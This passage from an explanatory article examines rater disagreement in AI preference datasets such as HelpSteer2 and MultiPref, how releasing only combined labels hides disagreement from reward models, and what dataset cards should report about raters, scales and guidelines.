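The assumption that each item has one correct answer also makes large panels look wasteful. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues wanted to avoid training on items whose "ground-truth preference" they could not estimate confidently. In the newer dataset, they treated large disagreement as a sign that an item was too subjective or that raters had missed something important. Both are sensible reasons to remove an item if the aim is a clear verdict, but a developer studying differences in taste needs subjective items.

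*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines why raters disagreed in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. It counts an item as divided if raters favoured different answers and at least one preference was more than slight. By this definition, 39% of items in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divided. Raters had strong preferences on both sides in 11% of all MultiPref items and 15% of all HelpSteer2 items.

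The researchers then read samples of the divided items and looked for causes, allowing more than one per item. Differences over length contributed to the disagreement in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, while errors in the answers contributed in only 14% and 24%. The researchers agreed only moderately with one another about the causes. Still, the results suggest that carelessness doesn't explain most disagreement.

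Many developers also publish only the combined label. Zhang and colleagues note that both datasets originally came out this way. They later released the individual ratings with the original developers' support. For HelpSteer2, their release added about 2,000 items to the original 10,000, because the first release had left out items with high disagreement.

The missing ratings affect what a model can learn. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on HelpSteer2's combined ratings and tested it on new items. On average, the model scored one answer 1.57 points above the other when raters agreed and 1.22 points above when they were divided. On items where raters strongly preferred opposite answers, the gap was 1.34. A developer who receives only the combined labels cannot directly detect that the model is overconfident on items that divided raters.

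### What a dataset card should report

A dataset card is a short document that describes how the developers made a dataset. The number of raters per item, K, is often hard to determine from the card, because "we used 50 raters" may mean fifty people per item or fifty in total.

*Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (Geiger, Yu and colleagues, 2020) reviewed papers that trained classifiers on Twitter posts. Among the 74 papers with newly collected human labels, 55% gave a number of annotators, but some gave the total and others the number per item. In 46% of the papers, it wasn't clear whether more than one person had labelled any item. Only 11% linked to the labelled data. These papers are old and come from one field, so the percentages may not apply to today's feedback datasets, but the same omissions would make those datasets just as hard to judge.

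The company that recruits the raters can also affect the ratings. In HelpSteer3-Preference, one company supplied the raters for general, scientific and programming questions, and their combined ratings clustered around a clear preference for one answer. Another company supplied the multilingual raters, whose ratings clustered around zero, meaning no preference. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first company may have trained its raters to give stronger judgments, or that the multilingual prompts were easier, which made the answers more alike. A reader who doesn't know who recruited and trained the raters could mistake a difference in instructions for a difference between populations.

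| What the card should report | What a reader can judge |
|---|---|
| The lowest, median and highest number of ratings per item, before and after filtering | K, and whether the average hides items with very few ratings |
| The scale as raters saw it, including labels, neutral options and limits on their use | G, and whether the scale forced people to take sides |
| Any merging or conversion of scores before release | How much of the original detail remains |
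| The number of people, how many items each rated, and a pseudonymous identifier with every rating | M, individual habits, and whether a few people dominate |
| How and where the developers recruited people, and who trained them | Which population the ratings can represent |
| Everything raters saw before answering, including other ratings, AI suggestions and shared guidance | Independence |
| Every original rating, with the rule for removing or combining ratings | Whether the filtering removed disagreement |
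| Repeated ratings by the same people, and the time between them | Momentary error |

Developers should publish their rater guidelines in full, as NVIDIA did, so that readers can look for instructions that might have pushed all the raters in the same direction. Stating only whether raters worked independently isn't enough. NVIDIA could truthfully say that its raters did, and it also banned them from using language models, but they still followed shared guidelines.
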